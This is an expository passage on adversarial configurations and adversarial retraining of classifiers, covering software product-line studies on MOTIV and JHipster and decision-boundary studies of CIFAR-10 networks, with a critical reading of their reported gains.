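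The developers generated a sample of videos, used an automatic check to label each one acceptable or not, and trained a classifier to predict the label from the video's settings. The classifier is bound to make errors where the sample contains few configurations of those settings. The proposal is to start from a configuration with a known label, follow the gradient until the classifier's prediction is likely to change, add the new configuration to the training set with the original label, and retrain.

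An adversarial configuration can also reveal faults outside the classifier. Some of the resulting videos had unrealistic colours that neither the rules about permitted settings nor the automatic check had excluded. The developers could then correct the rules or the check.

Temple, Perrouin and colleagues (*Empirical Assessment of Generating Adversarial Configurations for Software Product Lines*, 2021) tested the idea on MOTIV and on JHipster, a generator of web applications. For JHipster, the classifier predicts whether a configuration will build. With large enough steps, their attacks changed the classifier's answer for every configuration they generated. Random changes succeeded at most 62.5% of the time on MOTIV and about half the time on JHipster.

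The 100% success rate is less impressive than it seems because the classifier was linear. Its gradient points the same way everywhere, so a long enough move along it will cross the boundary unless the limits on the settings prevent it. The random changes went with or against the gradient by chance, so we would expect them to succeed around half the time.

The study also counted a change in the classifier's answer as an error, apparently without generating the product to check. But changing a video's settings may remove the noise, so some of these "misclassified" configurations could be acceptable and correctly labelled by the classifier. Temple and colleagues say that experts need to examine them. If the old label is wrong, retraining on it teaches the classifier a mistake.

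The researchers then added 25 adversarial configurations to the training set. They used two attack programs, their own and the open library SecML. They trained the classifier on the original MOTIV sample, in which about 10% of videos were unacceptable, and separately on a sample balanced with artificial examples.

| Attack program and training set | Accuracy before | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
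| Own program, original | 90.8% | None |
| Own program, balanced | 92.3% | Gain of about 1.5 to 2 points |
| SecML, original | 90.8% | Gain of up to 2 points with the smallest changes, otherwise mostly a loss |
| SecML, balanced | 95.1% | Mostly a loss with small changes, a slight gain with large ones |

On JHipster, retraining made almost no difference. All these experiments used ordinary test configurations, so the figures measure general accuracy. They don't show whether the retrained classifier still had the blind spots the attack had found.

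### Whether retraining repairs the rule

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues examined the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy before and after retraining. They replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions under the correct labels and continued training. Accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images in the direction of the old perturbations, but changed far less around 1,000 images they had not replaced. Retraining had corrected the network's answers near the chosen images and left most of its decision rule unchanged.

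Even near the 100 images, a longer margin in the old direction doesn't rule out a nearby error in another. Finding out requires a new attack on the retrained network that can use any direction. Adversarial training repeats such attacks throughout training, and its effect is much broader. In the adversarially trained networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured, margins were longer across the frequency bands. For L2 perturbations, then, adversarial training changed the rule rather than just moving the errors. As usual with adversarial training, accuracy on clean images fell, by about ten points to 82.9% for the CIFAR-10 network.

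The changes can also appear in unexpected places. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in adversarial training were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Something similar can happen on an artificial data set whose classes form widely spaced alternating bands along one direction and differ by a small amount, ±ε, along another. When ε was below 0.2, the network separated the bands and almost ignored the small difference. When ε was above 0.5, it used only the small difference. Moving the training points by a fraction of a unit in one direction had removed the boundaries in the other, and in this case the new rule was less robust than the old one. Adding corrected examples to a training set may therefore also change other parts of the classifier's rule.

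Protection against one kind of perturbation may also not work against another. The 2020 review cites experiments in which training against L∞ perturbations did not necessarily help against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. In the 2026 results, robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary ones on some natural adversarial images, which is the clearest sign of errors moving to other inputs. The RobustBench scores show that adversarial training removes many errors within the limit it was designed for, but they don't measure errors outside that limit.
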